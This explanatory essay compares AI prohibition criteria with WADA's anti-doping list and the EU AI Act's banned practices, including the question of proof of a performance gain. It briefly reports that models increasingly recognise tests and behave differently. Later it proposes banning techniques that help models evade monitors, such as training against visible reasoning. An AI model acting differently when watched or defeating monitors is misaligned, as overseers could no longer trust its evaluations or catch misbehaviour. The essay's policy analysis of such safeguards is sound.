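# Criteria for prohibiting AI training techniques and capabilities, and whether proof of a performance gain should be required

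## What it means to put an AI technique or capability on a prohibited list

A prohibited list is a published set of things that nobody may do, whatever precautions they take. For artificial intelligence (AI), the entries might be ways of training a system, its abilities, or its uses. Whoever draws up the list needs listing criteria, the conditions that count towards putting something on it. Legislators, treaty drafters and researchers have proposed such bans on quite different grounds, and they disagree about how much evidence a ban should require. One question is whether a technique must be shown to improve performance before anyone bans it. In sport, by contrast, anti-doping authorities openly list substances without that proof.

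When an AI technique or capability is on a prohibited list, nothing a developer does will make it lawful. Most AI regulation stops short of this and lets developers proceed if they meet certain requirements. A licence lets a developer go ahead once an authority has approved the system. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls this approval regulation and models it on American aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where companies need official clearance before they can sell an aircraft or a drug or run a reactor. A release condition leaves the system legal but requires a safeguard, such as keeping the model on the developer's own servers and filtering what users ask of it. A reporting duty is lighter still. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, oblige large developers to publish safety frameworks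 and report critical safety incidents.

### How developers train and test a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn one piece of text into another. Training determines the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In the first, pre-training, the developer runs an enormous collection of text through the model, which predicts what comes next. Each time it predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

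Post-training then shapes the base model for use. The developer may fine-tune the model by training it on further examples of the work it is meant to do. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the developer's software scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score, called a reward, can come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs. Some proposed bans concern what developers choose to reward.

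Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model went through the clues line by line, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. Writing out the steps tends to improve answers to hard problems. It also gives people an indication of how the model reached its answer.

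Developers test what a model can do with benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, and some benchmarks measure dangerous skills, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once most of them score near the top, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. In red-teaming, a group of people or another program tries to make the model misbehave. The results vary with the number of attempts and the tools the model can use. Testing can therefore show that a model has a dangerous capability, but a failed attempt does not show that the capability is absent, because a better tester might still succeed.

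### What a ban can apply to

A ban can apply to a technique, a capability, a practice, or the purpose for which someone trains a system. Legislators who wanted to stop people from imitating a real person's voice without permission would write a different rule depending on which of these they banned.

Banning the practice is the most familiar approach. Under the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorised digital replica of a person's voice or likeness available to the public would be liable to a civil suit. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June (Byte Back, 2026). The bill has exceptions for news, parody and several other uses. Liability would not depend on which software produced the replica or how the developer trained that software, and the same act would be lawful if the person consented.

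A rule can be based on a system's purpose, and Tennessee has had one of this kind in force since July 2024. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)* (2024), makes a person liable for distributing software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular individual's voice or likeness, if the distributor knows that the individual has not agreed. The Senate bill has a similar clause for products "primarily designed" to make unauthorised replicas of specific people, and also covers products with little other commercial use and products that the seller advertises for that purpose. Both texts impose liability when someone distributes the tool, but a legislature could apply the same test earlier, to training. The word "primary" weakens the test. As the National Law Review observed of the Tennessee law, software that can clone a voice as a secondary function may escape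 it altogether.

A capability rule would close that gap by forbidding anyone to offer a system that can produce a recognisable imitation of a real voice, whatever else the system does. The U.S. Senate bill does not go that far, because it includes a safe harbour for people who distribute products that are merely able to make replicas, so long as the products fall outside the purpose clause. A capability rule also needs a test, and someone must decide how close the imitation must be and who judges it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that a legal threshold should match the aim of the rule, and that results on capability tests may suit a rule against misuse better than a measure of resources such as the computing power used in training. Some capabilities appear unexpectedly during training, so a company could break a capability rule before it knew that it had.

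The remaining option is to ban a technique. For example, a hypothetical rule could forbid fine-tuning a speech model on recordings of an identifiable person who has not agreed. An inspector with access to the training records could check compliance without listening to any imitations. But the rule would not cover a general model that copies a voice from a short sample supplied by the user, and it would prohibit a linguist from training a model on archive recordings to study a dying dialect.

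A common position in debates over AI regulation is that governments should regulate uses and leave the underlying technology alone. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, replies that most regulated fields combine rules at several stages of a product's life, and that developers can prevent harm in ways users can't, such as by changing the training data. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the difficulty in terms of how far the regulated activity is from the harm. A model uses the same skill to write a phishing email as to write an honest marketing email, so a rule on the model tends to restrict both. A rule on uses can separate them, provided somebody can monitor the use.

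### The grounds for listing something

The most obvious criterion is actual harm, meaning that people have already suffered from the technique or capability. For example, AI has been used to make sexual images of people without their consent, and the European Union has added systems that produce such images to its list of prohibited practices. Potential harm is broader and covers harm that has not happened yet, including accidents.

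Potential for misuse is narrower than potential harm, because misuse requires intent. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as the deliberate use of AI to bring about harmful outcomes. One of its examples is MegaSyn, a program that proposes molecules for drug research and normally penalizes toxicity. In 2021 two researchers reversed that setting. Within hours, on an ordinary 2015 laptop, the program listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be more lethal than known chemical weapons. The researchers were only running a test, and the list itself injured nobody. The result would therefore have given a regulator strong grounds to act if the standard were potential for misuse, but none if it were actual harm.

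Evasion of oversight is a different kind of reason for prohibition, because the listed technique or capability may do no damage by itself. A program that strips the hidden watermark from AI-generated images hurts no one directly, but it removes one way for other people to detect fakes. Anderljung and Hazell think models built to do this are likely to do more harm than good. The same criterion could cover a training technique that makes a model harder to inspect.

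Some bans rest on the breach of a basic value, regardless of how much damage it causes. Tennessee's statute, for example, gives every individual a property right in their own voice. Someone who distributes an imitation is liable if they knew the person had not consented, and a singer who sues does not have to show that the recording fooled anybody.

A performance gain could play one of three roles in deciding whether to prohibit a technique. It could be sufficient, so that a large enough gain puts the technique on the list by itself. It could be one consideration among several. Or it could be necessary, so that a technique without a proven gain stays off the list however strong the other grounds are. Requiring proof of a gain gives it this third role, which is a much stronger position than saying that performance is relevant. Anderljung and Hazell do not include a performance gain in their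 conditions for restricting a capability, which are that measures at later stages are inadequate, that the possible harm is large, and that a restriction can curb misuse without doing much damage to legitimate use.

### Two meanings of "enhancement"

In sport, the athlete who takes the substance is the one who runs faster. With AI, there are two candidates for the one that improves, and arguments about proof of a performance gain go wrong when they switch between them.

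A technique may make a model better, which a developer can prove by training one version with the technique and another without it, then comparing their scores. A model may also make its user better at a task, which matters for a prohibited list when the user intends harm. Uplift, as this second gain is usually called, is how much better people do at a harmful task with the system than with other available means, such as a search engine or an older model. Measuring uplift requires human subjects. *From Turing to Tomorrow* cites field experiments on a harmless task, programming, in which access to an AI coding assistant was associated with a 26% increase in tasks completed, with the largest gains among less experienced programmers. An uplift study applies the same method to a harmful task, or to a safe stand-in for one.

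A technique can create risks without advancing the most capable models. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", cannot directly improve the best models because it needs a stronger model to copy. But according to Bengio and colleagues, it can spread advanced capabilities cheaply, even from models whose owners keep them closed, so a regulator could still have reason to worry about who obtains the student model. Conversely, a technique that raises a model's scores in school mathematics improves its performance but may be of no use to someone planning a poisoning.

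### Who must prove what, and how firmly

The side that carries the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and it loses when the evidence is thin. Under the approval regulation that Mark and Scher describe, the developer carries the burden and must demonstrate safety through testing and analysis before release. They contrast this with a scheme to classify AI research as secret. American courts would probably treat that scheme as a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it occurs, and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The same scientific uncertainty would therefore keep a model off the market under approval regulation but allow a paper to be published under the secrecy scheme.

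The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. An ordinary civil claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The range is wider in AI, from "cannot be ruled out" at the bottom to a gain demonstrated in a controlled trial at the top. Several developers applied the lowest standard to themselves in 2025, when they released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

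A regulator can err by banning something harmless or by permitting something harmful, whatever standard it must meet to impose a ban. ITIF's *The NO FAKES Act Needs Changes to Protect Video Games* (2026) warned of the first error in the voice bill, which defines digital replicas broadly, because games depend on such replicas for realistic characters. Raising the standard makes the first error rarer and the second more common.

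How to trade one against the other depends on what each costs. Anderljung and Hazell offer a way of setting out the sum for any restriction, by multiplying two ratios:

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

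The harm a restriction prevents exceeds the value it destroys if the value ratio times the restriction's targetedness is above 1. In an invented example, a voice-cloning tool has one misuse for every 50 honest uses, and a misuse does 20 times as much harm as an honest use does good, so the value ratio is 20/50, or 0.4. A ban that everyone obeys stops all misuses and all honest uses, so its targetedness is 1 and the product is 0.4, which means the ban does more harm than good. A filter that blocks 60% of misuses and 10% of honest uses has a targetedness of 6 and a product of 2.4, so it is worth having.

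Suppose each misuse did 200 times as much harm. The ban would then have the larger net gain, even though its product would rise only to 4 and the filter's to 24. If an honest use is worth one unit, the ban gives up 50 units to prevent 200, a net gain of 150, while the filter gives up 5 to prevent 120, a net gain of 115. Severe harms can therefore favour an outright ban even when a more precise tool exists. But this depends on people obeying the ban. If half the misusers ignore it, the ban prevents only 100 units of harm, and the filter has the larger net gain.

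Before release, a regulator has no count of misuses, so it must either estimate them or wait. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, because acting early risks entrenching rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed to harm. Curl and Rozenshtein think the case for acting beforehand is stronger where harm is hard to reverse, such as when a faked recording sways an election that cannot be rerun. They add that making rules in advance requires predicting the harm, and that such rules can easily be too broad for a technology with so many applications.

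## The anti-doping list, which does not require proof that a substance works

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) publishes a list of substances and methods that athletes may not use, and it can add a substance without showing that the substance improves performance. WADA was founded in 1999, the year after a doping scandal at the Tour de France. *The World Anti-Doping Code 2015* (Duval, Ram and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a public-private hybrid. It is legally a Swiss foundation, and public authorities and sports governing bodies have equal numbers of seats on its executive bodies. Its rulebook, the World Anti-Doping Code, binds the whole Olympic movement.

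The 2021 edition of the Code is in force until 31 December 2026, and WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* replaces it the next day. The list is a separate document, which WADA reissues at least once a year. The current list took effect in January, according to World Rugby's *WADA publishes 2026 Prohibited List* (2025), and the Athletics Integrity Unit's *Understand the Prohibited List* already links to the next one. The criteria for inclusion on the list are in Article 4.3 of the Code and are the same in both editions, except for the evidence WADA needs.

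### Any two of three criteria

WADA can consider a substance or method for the list if it meets any two of three criteria: it enhances sport performance or has the potential to, alone or in combination with others; it poses an actual or potential health risk to the athlete; and its use violates the "spirit of sport". The introduction to the Code defines this spirit as the ethical pursuit of excellence through perfecting one's natural talents, and illustrates it with values such as courage, honesty, respect, and fun and joy.

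A drug that endangers athletes and violates the spirit of sport can go on the list even if it slows them down, because meeting those two criteria is enough. Enhancing performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a ban. When WADA does rely on performance, it only has to find that a substance has the potential to enhance it, so a plausible mechanism may be enough when there is no trial.

The usual test case is cannabis, which WADA bans in competition, although a comment in the Code gives marijuana as an example of something athletes are more likely to have taken for reasons unrelated to performance. Anti-Doping Database's *Suggested Changes in List Criteria* discusses a proposed rewording that would have made performance enhancement a requirement for listing, and points out that cannabis could then have come off the list.

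A substance that meets two criteria is eligible for the list, but WADA may still leave it off. WADA needs that discretion because the criteria are very broad. Hard training, for example, improves performance and carries a risk of injury, so on a literal reading it qualifies for consideration, and it remains legal because of WADA's judgement.

Whether a substance works is also irrelevant when an athlete is accused. An athlete commits a violation if a laboratory finds a prohibited substance in their sample, whether or not they meant to take it. Under Article 2.2.2, the success or failure of the use is "not material" to a charge of using a substance, so taking a prohibited drug that has no effect is still a violation.

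### The separate route for masking agents

A masking agent hides the use of another prohibited substance from testers. Under Article 4.3.2, WADA needs only scientific evidence that a substance has the potential to mask. It does not have to show that the substance enhances performance, poses a health risk or violates the spirit of sport. The wording is also firmer for masking agents, which "shall also be included", than for substances that meet two of the general criteria, which "shall be considered for inclusion".

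Diuretics are the standard example. They increase urine production, which dilutes any banned drug in a sample and makes it harder to detect. Heuberger and Cohen (2018), in *Review of WADA Prohibited Substances*, reviewed studies of their effect on athletes and concluded that, if anything, diuretics make performance worse. In one experiment, trained runners were slower over 1,500, 5,000 and 10,000 metres after taking 40 milligrams of the diuretic furosemide, and the difference was statistically significant at the two longer distances. A diuretic might still help a boxer get into a lighter weight class by shedding water, but the case for listing diuretics does not depend on that, because WADA would struggle to enforce the rest of the list if athletes could freely dilute their samples.

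### From "scientific evidence" to "WADA's determination"

Under the 2021 edition, a finding of potential enhancement or of a health risk must be based on "medical or other scientific evidence, pharmacological effect or experience". This standard was never demanding, since experience alone is enough and no controlled trial is required. The 2027 edition drops this requirement for both criteria and relies instead on WADA's own determination, made after consulting its Prohibited List Expert Advisory Group.

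The change to Article 4.3 entered the drafts during 2025. When WADA circulated the first draft in 2024, its summary of the main amendments, *2027 Code & IS Update Process*, listed none to that article. The second draft, open for comment from February to May 2025, had the new wording but did not require WADA to consult anyone. The final text, which WADA scheduled for approval in Busan, South Korea, on 5 December 2025, added the duty to consult the expert group.

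WADA, by contrast, tightened the standard for masking agents. The 2021 edition allows them to be listed on the basis of scientific evidence, pharmacological effect or experience, but WADA removed the last two. From January 2027, masking is the only ground in Article 4.3 that requires scientific evidence.

WADA presented the new wording as a clarification, arguing that its decisions about the list had never been open to challenge. The Canadian Centre for Ethics in Sport, Canada's anti-doping body, asked it to keep the old criteria. CCES (2025) accepted that the words "sole discretion" elsewhere in the article already left the decision to WADA, but thought the reference to evidence was good for transparency. The change takes no legal remedy away from athletes, since they had none before, but it removes a published standard that critics could use to judge a particular listing.

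### Watching a substance before banning it, and exempting patients

WADA also runs a monitoring programme under Article 4.5 for unlisted substances that it wants to watch for patterns of misuse. It publishes their names, and laboratories then look for them in the samples they already receive and report what they find. WADA shares anonymous totals for each sport at least once a year. A positive result is not a violation. WADA can also use the programme for listed substances, for instance to see how many athletes combine several drugs at low doses.

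Monitoring measures how many athletes take a substance, not whether it helps them. A substance can therefore move from the monitoring programme to the prohibited list because it has become popular, without any new evidence about its effects.

An athlete who needs a prohibited substance for a medical condition can apply for a therapeutic use exemption. National athletes apply to their national anti-doping organisation, and those who compete internationally apply to their sport's international federation. WADA says athletes must normally apply before they use the substance, though retroactive exemptions exist. The 2027 edition adds a reduced suspension of two months for some athletes who had a genuine medical need but do not qualify for a retroactive exemption.

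Athletes can appeal against the refusal of an exemption, ultimately to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, but not against the list itself. Article 4.3.3 makes WADA's decisions on the list final, and specifically rules out the argument that a substance has no potential to enhance performance, poses no health risk, does not mask anything or does not violate the spirit of sport. Exemptions allow some athletes to use listed substances, so the rule is slightly softer than a ban with no exceptions.

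### What controlled trials have found

Heuberger and Cohen, two clinical pharmacologists in Leiden, asked how much of the list would remain if proof of enhancement were required. They searched the medical literature for trials of each of the 23 classes of substance on the 2018 list. They counted a trial as good evidence only if it randomly assigned trained athletes to the drug or to a comparison such as a placebo, and neither the athletes nor the researchers knew who was getting which. The trial also had to measure something close to sporting performance, such as muscle strength for weightlifters or the time runners took to cover a distance.

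Five classes passed. A sixth, growth hormone, had similar evidence but only from untrained people. For 11 classes there were no well-designed studies, and for the remaining six the studies pointed to no benefit. All of the positive evidence came from 11 trials with 266 people:

| Class | Trials | People | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anabolic agents (such as testosterone) | 3 | 91 | Strength, by 10–23% |
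| Beta-2 agonists (asthma drugs) | 3 | 39 | Strength, by 6–11%; peak sprint power, by 2–6% |
| Stimulants | 2 | 29 | Knee strength, by 9%; sprint power, by 3%; 1,500-metre time, by 2% |
| Glucocorticoids (anti-inflammatory steroids) | 1 | 10 | Force of a one-legged hop, by 11% |
| Beta-blockers (drugs that slow the heart) | 1 | 33 | Shooting accuracy, by 13% |
| Growth hormone, in untrained people | 1 | 64 | Sprint capacity, by 4% |

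Without the growth hormone trial, the evidence for the five classes that passed comes from ten trials with 202 people in total. None of the 23 classes had good evidence of a benefit in endurance sports.

That last finding is surprising because it includes erythropoietin (EPO), the hormone associated with doping in professional cycling. EPO increases the number of red blood cells, and trials consistently show that it raises the maximum rate at which the body takes up oxygen. Heuberger and Cohen did not accept oxygen uptake as a measure of performance, because among trained athletes it is a poor predictor of who wins. They also cite a double-blind trial, with Heuberger as lead author, in which EPO raised trained cyclists' maximum oxygen uptake by about 5% and their maximum power by 3%, but made no difference to their results in a time trial or an uphill road race.

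Whether EPO belongs among the classes with no proven benefit therefore depends on how performance is measured. In other trials, it increased how long people could cycle before exhaustion, by 9% in one group of trained subjects and by 22% in an untrained group. A regulator would have proof of a benefit if it accepted time to exhaustion as a measure of performance, but not if it insisted on race times. Heuberger and Cohen prefer race times because athletes pace themselves to a finishing line, and they warn against extending the result to elite riders or to every kind of endurance event.

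Some of the evidence that substances have no benefit is also thin. For narcotics such as fentanyl, it comes from one trial with eight cyclists, which is far too few to rule out a gain of 1 or 2%. A gain that small matters at the top of a sport, since a 2% improvement is worth about four seconds to someone who runs 1,500 metres in three and a half minutes. In a controlled trial, the main active ingredient in cannabis left grip strength unchanged and worsened cycling, but the participants were untrained men. The review is good evidence that most of the list is unproven, but much weaker evidence that most of it is useless, and Heuberger and Cohen acknowledge that the Code requires only a potential to enhance performance.

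The bans are partly responsible for the gap. Elite athletes would be the ideal trial subjects, since the rules are chiefly about them. But an elite athlete who took a banned drug in a laboratory would commit a violation, even for scientific purposes, because neither intent nor effect counts. Once WADA has listed a substance, researchers have to test it on amateurs and extrapolate. If the Code required proof in elite athletes, someone would have to produce it before the ban, and WADA could hardly strengthen the evidence afterwards.

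This doesn't excuse all of the missing research. Trained amateurs can take part in such trials, as they did in the EPO study, and Heuberger and Cohen think many more trials would be feasible. They also think the results would be useful even if they played no part in deciding what to ban. If a class of drug clearly does nothing, telling athletes so might put them off it, and anti-doping bodies could spend less on testing for it.

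### Meldonium

WADA put meldonium, a heart drug developed in Latvia, on its monitoring programme for 2015 and on the Prohibited List from January 2016. Its stated reason was that athletes were using the drug with the intention of enhancing their performance, which leaves open whether it worked. Heuberger and Cohen cite a 2016 editorial that concluded nobody had studied the drug's effect on performance in trained subjects.

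The Code at the time allowed WADA to infer a drug's potential to enhance performance from its pharmacological effect or from experience. Meldonium partly blocks the body's use of fatty acids as fuel. In theory, this makes muscles rely more on glucose, which takes less oxygen to burn, and WADA could cite that effect. The experience it could cite was that many athletes were taking the drug.

Neither is strong evidence, because athletes take plenty of things that don't work and plausible mechanisms often fail when tested. Heuberger and Cohen give the example of corticotrophin, a hormone that should in theory spare the muscles' store of carbohydrate but made no difference to cyclists' times over 20 kilometres. For trimetazidine, a drug that acts similarly to meldonium, they found a study in which patients with narrowed arteries could walk further, but nothing to suggest a benefit in healthy people.

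A rule that required proof would have kept meldonium off the list, perhaps permanently. If the drug works, waiting for trials would have left some athletes with an unfair advantage for years. If it doesn't, athletes have served suspensions, a serious penalty, for taking something that gave them no advantage. The ban still does little harm to sport, because healthy athletes don't need a heart drug and sick ones can apply for an exemption.

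### The argument over WADA's discretion

Critics of Article 4.3 object mainly to how much power it gives one organisation. WADA drafts the criteria, decides in its "sole discretion" whether a substance meets them, and cannot be overruled. The article does not require WADA to say which two criteria it relied on, though WADA does publish explanatory notes on each year's changes. Duval and colleagues made a related complaint about how WADA wrote the 2015 Code. Outsiders could comment on the drafts, but the reasons for accepting some amendments and rejecting others remained "largely undisclosed".

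Heuberger and Cohen call the "spirit of sport" the most subjective of the criteria. It is hard to see how anyone would test a drug against values such as community or fun and joy. The Code also declares doping fundamentally contrary to the spirit of sport. If WADA applies that declaration to any substance it is considering banning, the substance automatically meets this criterion and needs to meet only one of the others.

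Some anti-doping bodies want a narrower rule. In comments that WADA (2019) collected while revising the Code, Drug Free Sport New Zealand argued that the Code should concentrate on substances that are both harmful to health and aimed at enhancing performance. WADA (2017) had already written, in a letter opening that revision, that whether to make potential enhancement a mandatory criterion had been "hotly debated twice" without consensus, and that its board did not want to reopen the debate.

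WADA argues in its defence that athletes accept the rules as a condition of taking part, much as they accept the offside rule, and that it consults governments and sports bodies on each year's list. In the 2017 letter it added that the Court of Arbitration for Sport and other courts had consistently upheld the Code. According to WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*, more than 600 athletes and athlete commissions from over 60 countries answered a WADA consultation in 2025, and a majority thought the Code's rationale, including the spirit of sport, was important. But the respondents were self-selected, and a person can value the spirit of sport without wanting it to decide which drugs are allowed.

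A more practical argument for making the list final is the number of cases. WADA reviews roughly 2,500 doping decisions a year. If every accused athlete could dispute whether the substance worked, many hearings would turn into arguments about pharmacology, and different panels would reach different answers about the same drug. This is a good reason not to reopen the question in individual cases, but it does little to justify having no independent review when WADA first adds a substance, since each addition would need only one such review.

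### How far the model would carry over to AI

Nobody appears to have proposed these criteria for AI, so the comparison has no established advocates or critics. Writing about both AI and anti-doping tends to concern using AI to catch dopers. One example is the article described in *New peer-reviewed article advances a rights-based governance approach for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from AMADA, Azerbaijan's anti-doping agency.

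The masking route transfers best to AI. It bans substances that help athletes evade testing, and an AI equivalent could ban techniques that help models evade oversight, such as training a model against its own visible reasoning. Researchers can also obtain the evidence it requires without measuring performance. A laboratory can check whether a diuretic masks a steroid by giving people both and seeing whether the test still works. Similarly, a researcher can check whether a training technique defeats a monitor by comparing how often the monitor catches misbehaviour in models trained with and without it.

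Even so, the rule would need changes before it could be applied to AI. WADA's version covers only substances that hide the use of other prohibited things, so it depends on an existing list of prohibitions. People monitor AI systems mostly to catch behaviour that nobody has listed in advance, so an equivalent rule would have to protect the monitoring itself. The side effects of a ban would also matter more. A healthy athlete loses nothing of value by avoiding diuretics, but a technique that shortens a model's written reasoning might make the model cheaper to run as well as making its reasoning harder to follow. WADA handles legitimate uses by granting medical exemptions to individuals, and it's not obvious what the equivalent would be for a model with millions of users.

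The performance criterion transfers badly from sport to AI. An advantage for one athlete is a disadvantage for the others, and if every athlete took the same drug, they would all bear the health risks while the finishing order might hardly change. A gain in AI performance, however, is usually worth having for its own sake. If a model gets better at reading scans, patients benefit, and they benefit again if a rival company's model improves too. AI developers also compete with one another, but their products are useful to people outside that competition. Treating improvement as a reason for a ban makes sense only if one thinks more capable AI is itself the danger.

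The harm also falls on different people. The Code's health criterion concerns the athlete who takes the drug, and banning a drug to protect its user is somewhat paternalistic, which may be why a health risk is not enough by itself. The victims of a cyberattack or a cloned voice are third parties who agreed to nothing, and most people would think a sufficiently grave danger to them justified a ban without a second criterion.

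A two-out-of-three rule for AI would therefore be both too broad and too narrow. Almost any general improvement in training would qualify for the list, because it raises performance and has some potential for harm. But a system that could help someone make a biological weapon, and performed no better than existing systems, would meet only the harm criterion. To prohibit it, the regulator would have to argue that it also violated some basic value. That argument would be easy to make, but decisions about the most serious cases would then depend on the vaguest criterion.

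WADA's freedom from challenge would be even harder to justify for an AI regulator. It rests on the idea that athletes have agreed to the rules of a game and could stop playing. A company that builds AI can't opt out of the law, and courts in most democracies expect to be able to review a regulator's decisions. WADA can also accept a low standard of proof partly because little is at stake for people outside sport. If it wrongly lists a heart drug, the public loses almost nothing, but a wrongly banned training technique could delay useful products for everyone.

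The monitoring programme may be the part most worth copying. A regulator could name a technique that worries it, collect figures on how widely developers use it and publish the totals, without making anyone liable. This would ease the evidence dilemma. The weakness is that developers would be reporting their own use unless inspectors had access to the training records. In sport, the figures come from accredited laboratories, which test samples whether or not the athlete wants them to.

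## The European Union's list of prohibited AI practices

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has prohibited a list of AI practices since 2 February 2025. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Most are subject to few or no special requirements. High-risk systems, such as software that scans job applications, are legal if their makers meet a long set of requirements.

The European Union's list mostly prohibits uses of AI rather than methods of building it. *Article 5*, in the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their age, disability or economic situation. It also bans social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. AI may not be used to predict, solely from a person's profile, that they will commit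 a crime. Other entries cover emotion recognition at work and in schools, and most live face recognition by police in public places.

Most entries in Article 5 prohibit placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service or using it. They do not prohibit training one, so a company that built a social-scoring system but never supplied or used it would not breach the article.

The legislators explain their reasons in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals alone create no duties. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first official review of the list, traces the entries to recital 28, where legislators called such practices particularly harmful and abusive because they contradict values such as human dignity, equality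 and democracy. The main criterion for listing a practice is therefore that it violates a basic value, and nobody had to show that AI scores or manipulates people better than older methods do. Whether the system works does matter for two entries, counting toward prohibition in one and against it in the other.

### Manipulative techniques

Point (a) of Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. For the prohibition to apply, the system must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

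The word "or" lets a regulator begin a case with evidence of either intent or effect. Internal emails may show that a company set out to distort its customers' behaviour, or data on those customers may show that the distortion occurred. In either case, the regulator must also show the harm.

The ban on manipulative AI applies only if a system works or is likely to work, because the harm has to come from decisions people make under its influence. Suppose a company designs a sales chatbot to frighten people into buying insurance they don't need, but the chatbot is so clumsy that nobody believes it. The company had the objective of manipulating people, but a chatbot that influences nobody is unlikely to cause that kind of harm. Anti-doping rules, by contrast, apply whether or not the drug worked.

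This is a kind of proof of effectiveness, but the effect to be proved is a change in the victim's behaviour, and the model's test scores are irrelevant. A controlled experiment on customers, as in an uplift study, would give the strongest evidence, but the European Commission requires much less. In discussing AI-assisted fraud, it requires a "plausible causal link" between the use of the system and the victim's loss, and gives the example of a deepfake that impersonates a family member.

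It is less clear whether the prohibitions cover small losses spread over many people. Point (a) covers significant harm to a group, so it might apply to a system that tricked a million people out of €5 each. Point (b), on exploiting vulnerable people, mentions only harm to a person, so a regulator would find it harder to apply if the million victims were all pensioners. The Commission plans to watch how member states interpret the threshold for financial harm before deciding whether the existing prohibitions deal with fraud adequately.

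### Emotion recognition at work and in schools

Article 5 also bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's *Recital 44* page, legislators had "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions may vary from day to day. They said the systems have limited reliability, lack specificity (a frown can go with anger, concentration or a headache) and generalise poorly (a system that does well with one group of people may fail with another).

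The rest of the passage, in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 44 Risks and limits of emotion-recognising AI systems*, also cites the power that employers and schools have over the people they would monitor, and the intrusiveness of the monitoring. Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* likewise treats weak science and unequal power as joint reasons for the workplace ban.

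Poor performance therefore counts in favour of this ban. Unlike a useless drug, which leaves the result of a race unchanged, a useless emotion detector still produces a score that a manager may act on. If the software marks a call-centre worker as hostile because she has a flat voice, its inaccuracy causes the harm. A rule requiring proof of a performance gain would have exempted the least accurate products from the ban.

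Inaccuracy may not remain a reason to ban emotion recognition, because products improve. If the technology became reliable, the scientific objection would disappear, but the objection about intrusion would become stronger because an employer would learn what its staff really felt. The ban could be justified either way, as long as the legislators were right about the imbalance of power.

In *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, a submission to the Dutch data protection authority, the American privacy group EPIC argues that emotion recognition can't be fixed, because reading emotions from outward signs is probably impossible. People often look calm or amused when they are angry, for instance to avoid a quarrel. This is a good argument against treating a face as proof of a feeling, but a weaker argument that faces carry no information. A system that was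 right somewhat more often than chance could still find buyers.

The ban is oddly narrow if the science is so doubtful. Outside work and education, emotion recognition is only classed as high-risk, and its users must tell the people exposed to it. *In the name of security (against science)* (Caso, 2025) calls this a dangerous reversal of the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a risk should lead to caution. Unequal power might explain why the ban is limited to workplaces and schools, but it doesn't explain why border control is left out, since an asylum seeker has less power over a border guard than most employees have over their managers.

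Several respondents to the European Commission's consultation asked it to extend the ban to migration. The Commission declined for the time being, citing a lack of empirical evidence that the high-risk rules fail to protect fundamental rights. That puts the burden of proof on those who want a ban. Legislators have since postponed the high-risk rules for migration systems to December 2027, so nobody can gather that evidence before then.

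### How the Commission reviews the list

The AI Act requires the Commission to assess every year whether the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 needs changing. The first report came out on 20 May 2026. Within limits, the Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses itself, but changing Article 5 takes new legislation, so there it can only report a problem and propose a law. WADA, by contrast, rewrites its list on its own authority.

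The AI Act has explicit criteria for adding to its high-risk list but none for adding to its prohibited list. The European Commission therefore inferred two conditions from the law's purpose, both of which must hold. First, a new or emerging practice that Article 5 does not already cover must undermine EU values or rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Second, other EU legislation must leave a gap. A performance gain is not among the conditions, but the Commission expects "substantial evidence" that the existing bans are inadequate.

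It gathered evidence from governments, the public and records of past incidents. Most member states at the relevant meeting saw no need to amend the list, and nine confirmed this in writing. Their reason was that the bans had applied only since February 2025 and nobody could enforce them until August 2026.

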